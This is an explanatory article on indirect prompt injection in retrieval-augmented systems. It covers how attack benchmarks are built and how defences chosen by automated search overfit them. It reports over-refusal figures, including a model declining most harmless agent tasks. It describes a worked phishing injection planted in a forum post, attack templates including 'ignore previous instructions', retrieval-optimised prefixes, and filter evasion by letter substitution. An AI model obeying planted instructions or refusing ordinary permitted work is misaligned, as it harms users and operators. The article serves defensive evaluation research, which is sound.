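# Overfitting of prompt-injection defences selected on fixed attack benchmarks

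## What is prompt injection in a retrieval-augmented system, and how is a defence scored?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents fetched when the question is asked, as well as what it learned in training. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the technique in 2020, and products such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus now use it.

A retrieval-augmented system gives the model the user's question and the fetched documents as one run of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to obey and which only to read. Anyone who can place a document where the system will fetch it can therefore include an instruction that the model may follow. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers increasingly choose defences by automated search, in which a program tests many candidates against a fixed set of attacks and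 keeps the one with the best score. A defence chosen this way can overfit, meaning that it works better against the attacks in the set than against later ones.

Most published searches of this kind look for defences that protect tool-using agents, which are language models that can call software such as an email client or a banking interface. Agents read emails, web pages and files from strangers much as a RAG system reads its documents, so the results are relevant to RAG too. They don't apply perfectly, because an attacker usually wants an agent to take a particular action and a RAG system to give a particular answer.

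### One question through the pipeline

Suppose an electronics retailer runs a help assistant over its manuals, policy pages and customer forum, and a customer asks how long she has to return a laptop. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps such a system follows. Before the customer asks anything, software cuts every document into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The stored vectors form the index. When the question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too and finds the nearest chunks. A reranker, which is slower but more exact, re-orders this shortlist and passes on the top few. Software then pastes those chunks and the question into a prompt, beneath the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt),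 and the model answers that she has thirty days, with a link to the policy page.

Now a stranger writes an ordinary forum post about returning laptops, then adds a line telling any assistant that handles a returns question to send the customer to a certain web page to confirm her card number. The software chunks and indexes the post like any other. Because the post is about laptop returns, the retriever finds it, the reranker may well rank it highly, and the planted line enters the prompt next to the genuine policy. If the model follows the planted instruction, the retailer's own assistant sends the customer a phishing link, even though the stranger never had access to the model, the system prompt or the customer.

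Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on their own test applications. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions". They also described how an attacker can deliver the planted text by putting it on a page that a search will find, emailing it to an assistant that processes mail, or tricking users into pasting it in themselves. The text still worked on the model when human visitors to a web page could not see it.

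However, a planted document has to get through every stage. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) splits the attacker's job into a retrieval condition (the document must rank among the top results for the target question) and a generation condition (once in the prompt, it must steer the answer). Many evaluations check only the second. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Can It Reach the Generator?*, studied attacks that try to push a product up a shopping assistant's recommendations. Earlier researchers had tested these attacks by giving the doctored document straight to the model. Yin and colleagues instead re-indexed the doctored documents and ran the full pipeline, with ten documents going to the reranker and five to the model. When they attacked the document in tenth place, about a fifth of the doctored versions dropped out at retrieval. Blunt "ignore your task" attacks did worst, with only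 59% retrieved, because the added text weakened the document's match with the query. The reranker helped the attackers by moving doctored documents up the list. These figures come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one shopping dataset, so the exact losses may not transfer. But a test that pastes the attack directly into the prompt measures only the last stage, and can give a much higher attack success rate than a deployed pipeline would show.

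### Where a defence can sit

Each stage of the pipeline offers a place to intervene:

- At ingestion, a filter can remove suspicious documents before they enter the index.
- After retrieval, a classifier can inspect the fetched passages and drop any that look like attacks.
- When the software assembles the prompt, it can put markers around the retrieved text to set it apart from the operator's instructions.
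- The operator can harden the system prompt, for example with a warning to ignore instructions that appear inside documents.
- Developers can fine-tune the model, training it further on cases where the right response ignores a planted instruction.
- After the model has answered, a checker can compare the answer with the cited evidence and withhold it if the two do not match.
- If the system can act as well as answer, rules outside the model can restrict which tools it may use and which actions go through.

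All of these except fine-tuning leave the model unchanged. The others make up what engineers call a safety harness, the code and prompts around a model that control what it reads, which tools it may use and which actions are checked. An automated search can vary the harness most easily, and often can vary nothing else, since operators of closed models may be unable to fine-tune them against injection.

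### An injected instruction and a planted false fact

Suppose the attacker's forum post had contained no instruction, only the false claim "The retailer extended its laptop return period to ninety days in March." The model might repeat the claim and give the customer a wrong answer, but it would be working as its designers intended, because it is meant to use the retrieved documents as a source of facts.

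Researchers disagree about whether planting false information counts as prompt injection. *ToxicRAG* (2026) plants declarative misinformation and describes its goal as related to, but distinct from, prompt injection. Mu and colleagues likewise put data poisoning and injected instructions under separate headings. But the preprint *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes *PoisonedRAG*, which works by crafting false knowledge, among the prompt injection attacks it defends against.

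The label matters because a defence can be excellent against one kind of attack and useless against the other. Rai (2026), in the preprint *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to sit between the retriever and generator, read the question together with the retrieved text and flag planted instructions. On held-out cases from the same synthetic generator, it caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless passages. On 300 false-fact passages from *PoisonedRAG*, it caught 0.7%. Before training, the same model caught 14.3% of them, so training it to detect one kind of attack seems to have made it worse at detecting the other. Rai regards this as a limit of scope and not a failure to generalise. That is a fair description of the design, but an operator who faces both kinds of attack is still exposed. A benchmark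 with equal numbers of each would give this detector a catch rate of about 50%, which is far from its rate on either kind.

Jin and colleagues' defence works at ingestion. It looks for clusters of unusually similar documents, on the reasoning that attackers tend to plant several versions of the same text for the same question, so it does not depend on finding an instruction. After the defence cleaned the database, the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, fell from 97% to 6%.

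The wording of an instruction is a poor guide to whether it is an attack. Rai's example is "Delete all previous output", which is harmless in a disk-utility manual but hostile in the middle of a news article. Rai built 120 pairs in which the same sentence appears once innocently and once as an attack. The trained detector classified both cases correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 17.5% for a keyword filter. Manuals, recipes and policy pages are full of commands, and a defence that reacts to any command will block many of them, so evaluators need to count harmless text that is blocked as well as successful attacks.

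### Four fractions

In this example, an evaluator puts each of twenty questions to the retailer's assistant four times, with and without a planted instruction and with and without a defence. The counts below are invented.

| Outcome | No attack, no defence | No attack, defence on | Attack, no defence | Attack, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, attacker's goal not met | 18 | 15 | 7 | 11 |
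| Wrong answer, attacker's goal not met | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refused or blocked | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Attacker's goal met | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The defence lowers it from 12/20 (60%) to 2/20 (10%).

Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes correctly when no attack is present. It falls from 18/20 (90%) to 15/20 (75%). Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the system still completes the user's task without any harmful side effect. It rises from 7/20 (35%) to 11/20 (55%).

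The false refusal rate is the number of harmless requests that the defended system refuses, blocks or leaves undone because of the defence, divided by all harmless requests. Here it is 4/20, or 20%. Some systems refuse harmless requests even without the defence, so the evaluator has to run the same requests with the defence off to identify the refusals it causes.

The definitions of ASR and the two utilities follow *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of tool-using agents. It measures benign utility over 97 user tasks, but ASR and utility under attack over 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. False refusals have no settled definition. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) includes partial refusals in the count, and *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) includes harmless inputs that a separate guard labels unsafe.

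ASR alone would make the invented defence look better than it is, because six of the twenty attacked questions ended in a refusal, which counts as a failed attack. The same problem appears in real evaluations. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks on AgentDojo tasks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed harmless tasks also fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), every defence with an output check met the low-ASR target by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned queries.

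The numerator of ASR also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. Success is fairly well defined for agents, but evaluators must still decide whether botched attempts count. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote code that inspects the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards, partly because a language model acting as judge might also be manipulated by the injection. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict count, which requires the completed harmful action with the right arguments, and a relaxed count, which also includes botched attempts.

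A RAG system outputs only text, so the measured success of an attack depends on how that text is interpreted. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in the preprint *Prevented is Not Protected*, used two methods to score the same saved answers to 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one planted passage. String matching counts any answer that contains the attacker's target phrase. By this measure, a defence called TrustRAG appeared to do nothing, with 60 successful attacks both with and without it. A language-model judge, which counted only answers that endorsed the target, found 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The researchers also checked by hand the 20 answers in which the defence had seemingly created a new success, and in 14 of them the system had mentioned the attacker's claim in order to question or reject it. A simple warning in the prompt to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the judge's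 count from 35 to 61. An automated search for defences uses whichever scoring rule its designers choose, so one that used string matching could have discarded TrustRAG as worthless in this setting.

### Overfitting, and where it comes from

In this setting, overfitting is a difference between two attack success rates:

overfitting = ASR met later − ASR on the set used for choosing

If the retailer picked its defence because attacks succeeded on only 10% of the twenty attacked questions, and attackers later succeed 35% of the time, the overfitting is 25 percentage points. An evaluation should report the undefended ASR on both sets alongside this number, because the gap could mean either that the defence suited only its own test or that the later attacks were stronger against every system.

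One source of overfitting is chance in the selection. If 2 of 20 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate (ASR) runs from about 3% to 30%. A search that compares many candidates on such a small set will tend to keep one that was lucky as well as good, and its ASR will then drift up on fresh cases of exactly the same kind. Published results often don't include enough information to judge the size of this effect. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, rated 61% of them as a high concern on uncertainty because they reported single figures without confidence intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests.

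Overfitting can also show up when the kind of attack changes. Attacks built on the same template or method form an attack family, and a defence may have learned features specific to one family. Testing it on more cases from that family would not reveal this. Rai's detector missed 0.6% of the attacks in its own test and 99.3% of the false-fact passages, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

The remaining source is an attacker who responds to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but has no real robustness, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at particular defences. An attacker facing the clustering defence in Jin and colleagues, for instance, can plant fewer documents or make them less alike. Some such attacks largely escaped detection, but they also succeeded less often.

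An evaluator can separate the three by testing in steps. For example, a chosen defence might have an ASR of 10% on the selection set, 16% on fresh cases from the same families, 30% on new families and 55% against an attacker who has studied it. Chance accounts for 6 points of the 45-point rise, the change of family for 14 and adaptation for 25. The split is approximate because an attacker who adapts will often switch families too. A study that tests only on the selection set and against an adaptive attacker can report only the total rise.

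## What do the fixed attack sets test, and what do they leave out?

Developers usually choose a defence using a public benchmark, but the number of cases in a benchmark can overstate the variety of its attacks. Benchmark builders typically write a few attack texts and combine them with many tasks or documents, so hundreds of cases may share a few wordings. A defence that recognises one of those wordings will pass every case that contains it.

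### How the cases multiply

Open-Prompt-Injection, the benchmark from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), treats an injection as a second task hidden in the data for a first one. An application gives the model an instruction and some data, and the attacker adds an instruction of their own to the data. Five templates for doing this recur across later benchmarks. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), which tests agents, defines them as follows:

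- The naive attack adds the new instruction to the data and nothing else.
- The escape-characters attack puts line breaks or tabs before the instruction, so that it looks like the start of a new section.
- The context-ignoring attack tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- The fake-completion attack first supplies an answer to the user's task, so that the model takes that task as finished.
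- The combined attack uses the last three devices together.

Researchers generate test cases by applying the templates to many pairs of tasks. *Attention Tracker* (2024), which proposes an injection detector, drew 2,000 test queries from the benchmark this way, using only four templates. *BASIS* (2026) uses six attack types, largely the same ones, in three wordings each. It also ends every attack with the same words: "Output nothing else. No punctuation, no explanation, no preamble." A detector trained on that data could score well by learning to spot the ending.

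How good a defence looks can depend on the mix of attack templates in the test set. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) reports results for each template separately. Without a defence, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model followed 10.55% of naive attacks and 88.25% of escape-character attacks. The "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's request after the data, cut these rates to 0.45% and 49.55%.

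BIPIA, from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), is more varied, with 30 types of text attack and 20 types of code attack. Each type has five instructions, for a total of 250 distinct instructions. BIPIA places them at the beginning, middle or end of emails, web pages, tables and other material. Combining a single email with the 75 text instructions reserved for testing, at all three positions, would yield 225 cases.

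BIPIA also has a partial safeguard against overfitting. Its builders split it by attack type, so a defence trained on one half is tested on unfamiliar goals in the other. However, *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection attacks, reports that the injected sentences are all plain commands, so the test attacks take the same form as the training ones.

In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task in a suite with every attacker goal in the same suite. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports 16 user tasks and nine goals in the banking suite, which make 144 pairs. An evaluator then wraps each goal in a template. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, used a single template for its static test of all four suites. With one template, the 144 banking pairs contain only nine attack texts. A defence that blocks one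 of the nine will probably block it in most of the 16 tasks, so a confidence interval that treats the pairs as 144 independent trials will be too narrow.

Results reported "on AgentDojo" may also come from different tests. The original benchmark has 629 pairs, whereas *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900, probably because later versions added some. *Render Before Reading* uses 130 pairs and counts an attack as successful if any of its templates works, which raises the ASR considerably. For example, if three templates each succeeded on 10% of pairs, independently of one another, the ASR would be 27%.

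Some AgentDojo scores reflect flaws in the test. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found injections that overwrite the content the user's task depends on. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill, so no defence could let the agent finish the task. *Render Before Reading* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default system prompt, but in the logs it often put off financial actions because the request was underspecified. To measure much more than this caution, the evaluators had to tell the model to act without asking for clarification.

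*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, preprint) has the largest collection of attacks for RAG. It runs 13 attack methods on 15 question-answering datasets and tests seven defences. Seven of the attacks are meant to force a particular answer, three to make the system refuse a chosen question, and three to make it refuse any question containing a trigger phrase. The methods generate new text for each question or trigger, so the wording varies more than in AgentDojo. But only three of the 13 are named as injected instructions, and several of the others plant false claims of the kind that Rai's instruction detector missed.

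### Attacks that few sets contain

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo and ASB, and found that all five rely on template attacks not tailored to the tasks. The user's requests in these benchmarks also contain every instruction the agent needs, which favours blunt defences. A defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction in every file would not lower the agent's score, but it would fail a user who asks the agent to follow the steps in an attached checklist. The newer benchmark AgentDyn includes tasks of that kind.

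*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared the kinds of attack in different benchmarks and found that two kinds are less common in most sets than in AgentPI, which was built around them: attacks on the same topic as the user's request, and attacks that work by manipulating content alone. StepJack, another specialised set, splits an attack across several documents that are harmless until the agent reads them together, so a filter that inspects one passage at a time could pass every piece.

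Letting many people write the attacks is one way to get more varied wording. The LLMail-Inject collection holds 208,095 unique attacks from a public contest in which entrants tried to hijack an email assistant. The entrants adapted their attacks to the contest's defences, but when a researcher replays them against a new defence, they are a fixed set, though a much more varied one than the others.

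### Does the planted text reach the model?

Most of these benchmarks hand the attack text to the model or put it where the agent will certainly read it. Yin and colleagues showed in their shopping-assistant experiment that many doctored documents were not retrieved. They also measured how often each of seven attacks got its product recommended in three settings. In the first, the model received ten documents directly, with the doctored one last. In the second, the doctored document was guaranteed a place in the ten-document shortlist, but a reranker chose which five the model saw. In the third, the document also had to be retrieved first. The figures below are averages over two retrievers.

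| Attack | Given directly to the model | Guaranteed place in shortlist | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review (persuasive text in the style of a review) | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason (persuasive text in the style of an explanation) | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP (text refined over repeated attempts) | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Three gradient-based attacks, average | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
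| All seven, average | 21.9% | 30.0% | 22.7% |

Yin and colleagues conclude from the fall in attack success between the second and third settings that earlier studies substantially overstated the threat. Success did fall for documents that started in tenth place, but it barely changed for those that started in sixth, averaging about 33% in both settings. In the first column, where the documents went directly to the model, average success was about the same as in the full pipeline, but TAP looked almost twice as effective as it was end to end and CORE-reason looked much weaker. CORE-reason repeats the customer's query in its text, which helps the document's ranking. The gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internals to tune a string of tokens, failed in every setting, so their failure can't be attributed to retrieval. A search that pastes attacks into the prompt may therefore give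 too much weight to the wrong attacks.

Plain injected instructions depend even more heavily on the document that carries them. Chang, Bao and colleagues (*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, USENIX Security 2026) planted an instruction on its own in 11 standard document collections and found that it never reached the top five results for an ordinary question. The instruction-override text in Yin and colleagues' experiment was easier to retrieve because it was attached to a product description that already matched the query.

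Chang and colleagues then showed that an attacker can overcome this barrier by adding a short string, optimised for the target question, to the front of the planted text. With about ten tokens (words or word fragments), a single planted document reached the top five almost every time in most of the collections. In the two hardest, MS MARCO and ArguAna, it typically did so more than 80% of the time with about 15 tokens. They also tested whether the attack changed the model's answer, using a planted instruction to reply "Yes" to any question. Success ranged from 10% to 100% across combinations of model and collection. In a separate test with several cooperating agents, one poisoned email led GPT-4o to leak login keys in over 80% of trials.

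These attacks assume that the attacker knows the question in advance and can query the system's embedding model. When Chang and colleagues optimised the string on one embedding model and used it against another, retrieval rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who guesses the model wrongly may fail, but a defender shouldn't rely on that.

Attack success also depends on the document collection. Chang and colleagues found that their attack failed more often where many genuine documents closely matched the question. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by adding correct passages to each dataset. With no defence in place, one prompt-injection attack on HotpotQA succeeded 99% of the time on the original dataset, 9% after a medium expansion and 3% after a large one. Some attacks declined less, such as the strongest on MS MARCO, which fell from 96% to 44%. A defence chosen on the original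 datasets and measured later on the expanded ones could appear to improve, even though only the collection had changed.

Yin and colleagues also tested defences, and their results show how narrow a held-out test can be. They fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2, a small injection detector from Meta, on documents from 104 queries and tested it on documents from other queries. With equal numbers of clean and doctored documents, the tuned guard averaged an F1 of 96.9%, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With nine clean documents for each doctored one, which is more realistic, F1 fell to 81.2% and about 29% of alarms were false.

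All seven attacks appeared in both the training and test data, so the guard only had to recognise known methods on new products. This weakens Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the surviving attacks are easy to detect. A guard can fail on less familiar attacks. The untuned version scored 95.6% on the instruction-override attack, which has obvious injection markers, but 0.5% or less on TAP and both CORE attacks.

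### String matching and a judge on the same answers

In Dahal and Xiong's comparison of scoring rules, TrustRAG appeared useless under string matching and effective under a judge model. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages, then resolves conflicts between the remaining passages and the model's internal knowledge. The experiment also covered a second dataset, Natural Questions, and another defence, KeywordAgg, which answers from each passage separately and then combines the results. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 100 when each question has one planted passage.

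| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, judge | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

Under string matching, TrustRAG's net effect on HotpotQA was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 points worse to 13 points better. Under the judge, the attack success rate was 26.6 points lower with TrustRAG than with KeywordAgg (interval 15.4 to 37.5), counting only questions where the judge gave a definite verdict on both. On Natural Questions, KeywordAgg did slightly better under string matching, but TrustRAG did better by 14.3 points (3.9 to 24.3) under the judge.

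The judge is the better measure here, but it is imperfect. When people checked 100 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, the judge agreed with them on 64 of the 69 where it gave a definite verdict on whether the answer endorsed the attacker's claim. It was uncertain about another 26. The main result on HotpotQA holds even if all ten of TrustRAG's uncertain answers were successful attacks, since the total would be 21, compared with 35 without a defence. The judge was much less useful on harmless questions. It was uncertain whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions, so TrustRAG may achieve its low ASR by giving vague answers. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defences to a common setup, so these figures may not match those of the original versions.

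The judge's instructions can also change the results. In its BIPIA test, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) told the judge to count any influence from the injected instruction as a successful attack, even if the model also did the user's task, and to lean towards success when unsure. This rule is cautious for a security test, but it will give a higher ASR than one that counts only answers endorsing the attacker's claim.

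Ordinary software errors can distort results just as much. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's code saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's answers. When they recovered the full text, KeywordAgg's string-match count on HotpotQA rose from 23 to 60. An automated search would have favoured the truncated version, because a shorter answer is less likely to contain the attacker's phrase.

### When the same authors write the attacks and the defence

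The preprint *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) presents a RAG benchmark and a defence to run on it. The benchmark has 847 attack cases (200 base templates and 647 variations on them) in five categories, including data theft and instruction override. The defence has three layers: a filter on retrieved passages, a restructured prompt that marks those passages as reference material, and a check on the model's answer. Across seven language models, all from 2023, the average attack success rate fell from 73.2% to 41.0% with the filter alone, to 23.4% with the new prompt added, and to 8.7% with all three layers.

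These figures are good evidence that the layers complement each other on this set of attacks. In a test on 500 harmless passages, the full defence wrongly flagged 5.7%, so it didn't get its low ASR by blocking everything.

Results on a fixed attack set are much weaker evidence about attacks outside it. For example, Ramakrishnan and Balaji's filter compares each passage with stored examples of known attacks and looks for words such as "ignore" and "override", while the basic attacks in their benchmark use phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They describe no held-out set and don't say whether the stored examples came from the benchmark. The filter cut the success of basic attacks by 78% but of advanced ones by only 42%, so its overall score depends on how many of each they wrote.

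The 847 cases also measure attack success less precisely than their number suggests. For one model tested once per case, an attack success rate of 8.7% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 11%. If variations on the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 200 cases, and the interval widens to about 5.5% to 13.5%. Both intervals apply only to attacks like those in the set, so the success rate of new kinds of attack could fall outside them.

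Ramakrishnan and Balaji report that the models kept 94.3% of their normal performance with the defence in place, but they measured this partly on MMLU and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense that involve no retrieval. An operator would need to know how often the assistant still answers correctly from its own documents, and what happens when attackers change their approach. Ramakrishnan and Balaji acknowledge that they assumed attackers would not do so.

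## How does an automated search choose a defence?

An automated search finds a defence by trial and error. A program proposes a candidate, tests it on attack cases and harmless cases, scores it, and keeps or discards it. The failures then guide the next proposal. In recent systems a language model writes the proposals, usually after reading transcripts of the attacks that succeeded.

```
kept = [undefended system, any hand-written defences]
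failures = []
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = propose(kept, failures)
    run candidate on the attack cases and the harmless cases
    ASR = successful attacks / attack cases
    utility = harmless tasks completed / harmless tasks
    if ASR and utility pass the acceptance rule:
        add candidate to kept
    add the candidate's failures to failures
winner = best-scoring defence in kept
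test winner once on the held-out cases
```

Suppose the electronics retailer runs this loop on its help assistant. The first candidate adds a warning to the system prompt, and four of the twenty attacks still succeed, all in forum posts written to look like policy pages. The model that writes the proposals reads those four conversations and suggests labelling every forum passage as customer-written. If the label stops two more attacks and the assistant still answers the harmless questions, the program keeps the label and continues with the two remaining attacks.

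The development set contains the cases the search uses to choose a defence. The held-out set contains cases that play no part in the choice, and it stops being held out once someone uses its results to revise the defence. Papers report scores from both sets, but only a held-out score gives much evidence of how a defence performs against attacks that were not used in the search.

### What the search can change

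The smallest searches only adjust parts that already exist. If the retailer has four filters, and each can be off or set to one of ten thresholds, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations. A simple program can try them all without a language model. A search over prompt wordings has far more candidates, but a prompt works only if the model follows it. In the largest searches, a model writes the whole harness as a program. That program can track where each piece of text came from, store earlier steps, call a second model, and block an action regardless of the first model's output.

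A richer search space can fit a benchmark more closely because it contains more ways to single out the benchmark's cases. A program could store the nine attack texts in AgentDojo's single-template banking suite and delete any passage containing one of them. It would score 0% ASR with no loss of utility, but it would stop no other attacks. A filter that applies a threshold to each passage's suspicion score can't do this, because it has to treat passages with equal scores alike. If an attack scores the same as a genuine policy page, the filter blocks both or neither.

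The same freedom lets a search find good defences that no threshold could express, such as a check that a payment matches what the user asked for. If the nine stored texts and the payment check both stop every attack in the development set, they get the same score.

Four preprints describe automated searches, listed here from the smallest search space to the largest. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) allows only small edits to a prompt and a list of rules. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new attack detectors. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, which develops a written policy and a set of rules for blocking actions. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets a model rewrite all the code around an agent.

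| Search | What can change | Rule for keeping a candidate | Did the search use the reported cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, Enmo Safety | Text patterns, a threshold, guidance and prompt clauses | Unsafe replies must not rise, benign refusals may rise by at most 2 points, and one of the two must improve | No, but the researchers read test failures before redesigning the harness and testing it on new cases |
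| Liang and colleagues, CAITLYN | New detectors, as scripts or prompts | The detector must catch several attack samples and leave harmless text alone | Apparently yes for the main result, no for a second experiment |
| Ruan and colleagues, HARD | Policy text and rules that block tool calls | None stated; each update replaces the last version | No |
| Li and colleagues, EvoSafeHarness | Policy text and any code around the model | Highest value of utility minus ASR | No, but the AgentDojo search and test cases share one attack template |

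All four protect agents or chat models, and none searches over a RAG question-answering pipeline. The closest cases are CAITLYN's planted web pages and files, and a test in Enmo Safety that asks a model to summarise a message containing a planted instruction.

### Small edits to prompts and patterns

Enmo Safety starts from a hand-written harness. The harness checks the user's request and any untrusted document against a list of text patterns for attacks and harmful topics. It adds guidance to the prompt when a pattern matches, and can replace a risky answer with a refusal. It also puts untrusted text inside tags and tells the model to treat that text as data, a technique called spotlighting.

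In Khan and colleagues' search, a model called the reflector reads up to eight failures each round and proposes one edit from a menu of seven types. The software rejects edits that are too long or that contain phrases such as "always comply". Six benchmarks each supplied 20 cases for finding failures, 20 for deciding whether to keep an edit, and 25 for the test. The search ran for seven rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the protected model. Of eleven distinct proposals, the software rejected five before scoring, and four more failed on the cases used to decide whether to keep an edit. The remaining two were clauses instructing the protected model to refuse less.

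On the test cases, the share of planted instructions that Haiku followed fell from 8.0% without a harness to 0%, a change of two cases out of 25. The hand-written harness had already reached 0% before the search began, so the search did not cause this drop. The search did change how often Haiku refused harmless agent tasks, which was 77.8% without a harness, 88.9% with the hand-written one and 72.2% after the search. Haiku's compliance with openly harmful requests in the same three conditions was 0%, 1.3% and 2.7%. None of these before-and-after differences was statistically significant.

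The harness did worse on GPT-5.3-Codex, which had proposed the edits during the search but had never been the protected model. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.3% without a harness to 5.3% with the hand-written version and 10.7% with the version the search produced. The model had already refused none of the harmless requests, so clauses against over-refusal could only weaken its refusals of harmful ones. Injection success fell from 24% to 16% under both versions, but this improvement is doubtful because Khan and colleagues later noticed that their judge counted summaries that merely mentioned a planted instruction as successful attacks. With a corrected judge and new cases, GPT-5.3-Codex followed no planted instructions, with or without a harness.

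The search fitted its benchmarks even though its edits were small. One of the two accepted clauses begins "For benchmark tool-use tasks". The reflector's input contained only benchmark failures, and the clause passed because it helped on the development cases.

Small development sets can also make a search reject good candidates. In a later round, the acceptance rule rejected a redesign because Haiku's unsafe replies rose from two to three. On 290 new cases, GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of unsafe replies was 0% with that redesign and 1.9% with the version the researchers had kept. Each model ran only once on those cases, so the result gives more reason to distrust the rejection than to adopt the redesign.

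A further test covered six models and 300 new cases. A later version of the harness significantly reduced unsafe replies on the two weakest models, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, and made no significant difference on the other four. Khan and colleagues then checked whether the text patterns were responsible for the reduction. Attacks that triggered a pattern succeeded about as often as attacks that triggered none. The two groups contained different attacks, so this doesn't prove the patterns useless, but it suggests that the benefit came from the prompt and the spotlighting. Spotlighting alone stopped every planted instruction on all six models. The patterns were also easy to avoid, matching 38.7% of attacks in plain text but only 0.4% after simple tricks such as replacing letters with numbers.

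A search that scores only the whole harness would not reveal any of this. If the total score improves, the search keeps every part of the winning candidate, including parts that do nothing.

### Detectors written for newly seen attacks

CAITLYN checks incoming text against a library that starts with 24 defences, running quick scripts first and then a language model on any text that passes them. When an attack gets through, a language model writes a new detector to add to the library, and software tests the detector on known attacks and harmless text. Another model reviews the result. If the detector fails, the model that wrote it gets the reasons and tries again. Liang and colleagues took the idea from program synthesis, where each input that breaks a program becomes a requirement for the next version.

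They tested the system on 200 attacks of their own, hidden in files, search results and web pages. Many contain no obvious command. One file lists a company's real security contact and then gives the attacker's address in a later status field. A RAG system could easily fetch such a document, which falls somewhere between an injected instruction and a planted false fact.

With the starting library, between 77.0% and 79.5% of the attacks succeeded on three agents. Liang and colleagues gave the missed attacks to the detector-writing model, kept four of the resulting detectors and ran the attacks again. The success rate fell to about 39% on all three agents. The main text describes no separate test cases for this result, so the improvement seems to have been measured on the same attacks that the detectors were written to catch.

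In a second experiment, the researchers did split each of nine attack families into cases for writing detectors and cases for testing them, then introduced the families one at a time. The share of the 100 held-out attacks detected rose from 16% to 30%, while the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged stayed at 1.6%. Detectors for some families, including one based on ledger updates, caught every held-out case in their family. But the 70 attacks that went undetected all belonged to families that the detector-writing model had already seen.

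The first experiment counted completed attacks and the second counted detections, so the difference between 40 points and 14 points does not measure overfitting alone. The 14-point figure is still the better indication of how the system would perform against new attacks.

The results also depend on how the missed attacks are grouped when they are given to the model that writes the detectors. When the researchers supplied the missed attacks from all nine families at once, the system used about 20,000 tokens and produced no acceptable detector, because nothing it wrote could cover such a varied group. When they supplied one family at a time, it used about 105,000 tokens and produced four acceptable detectors.

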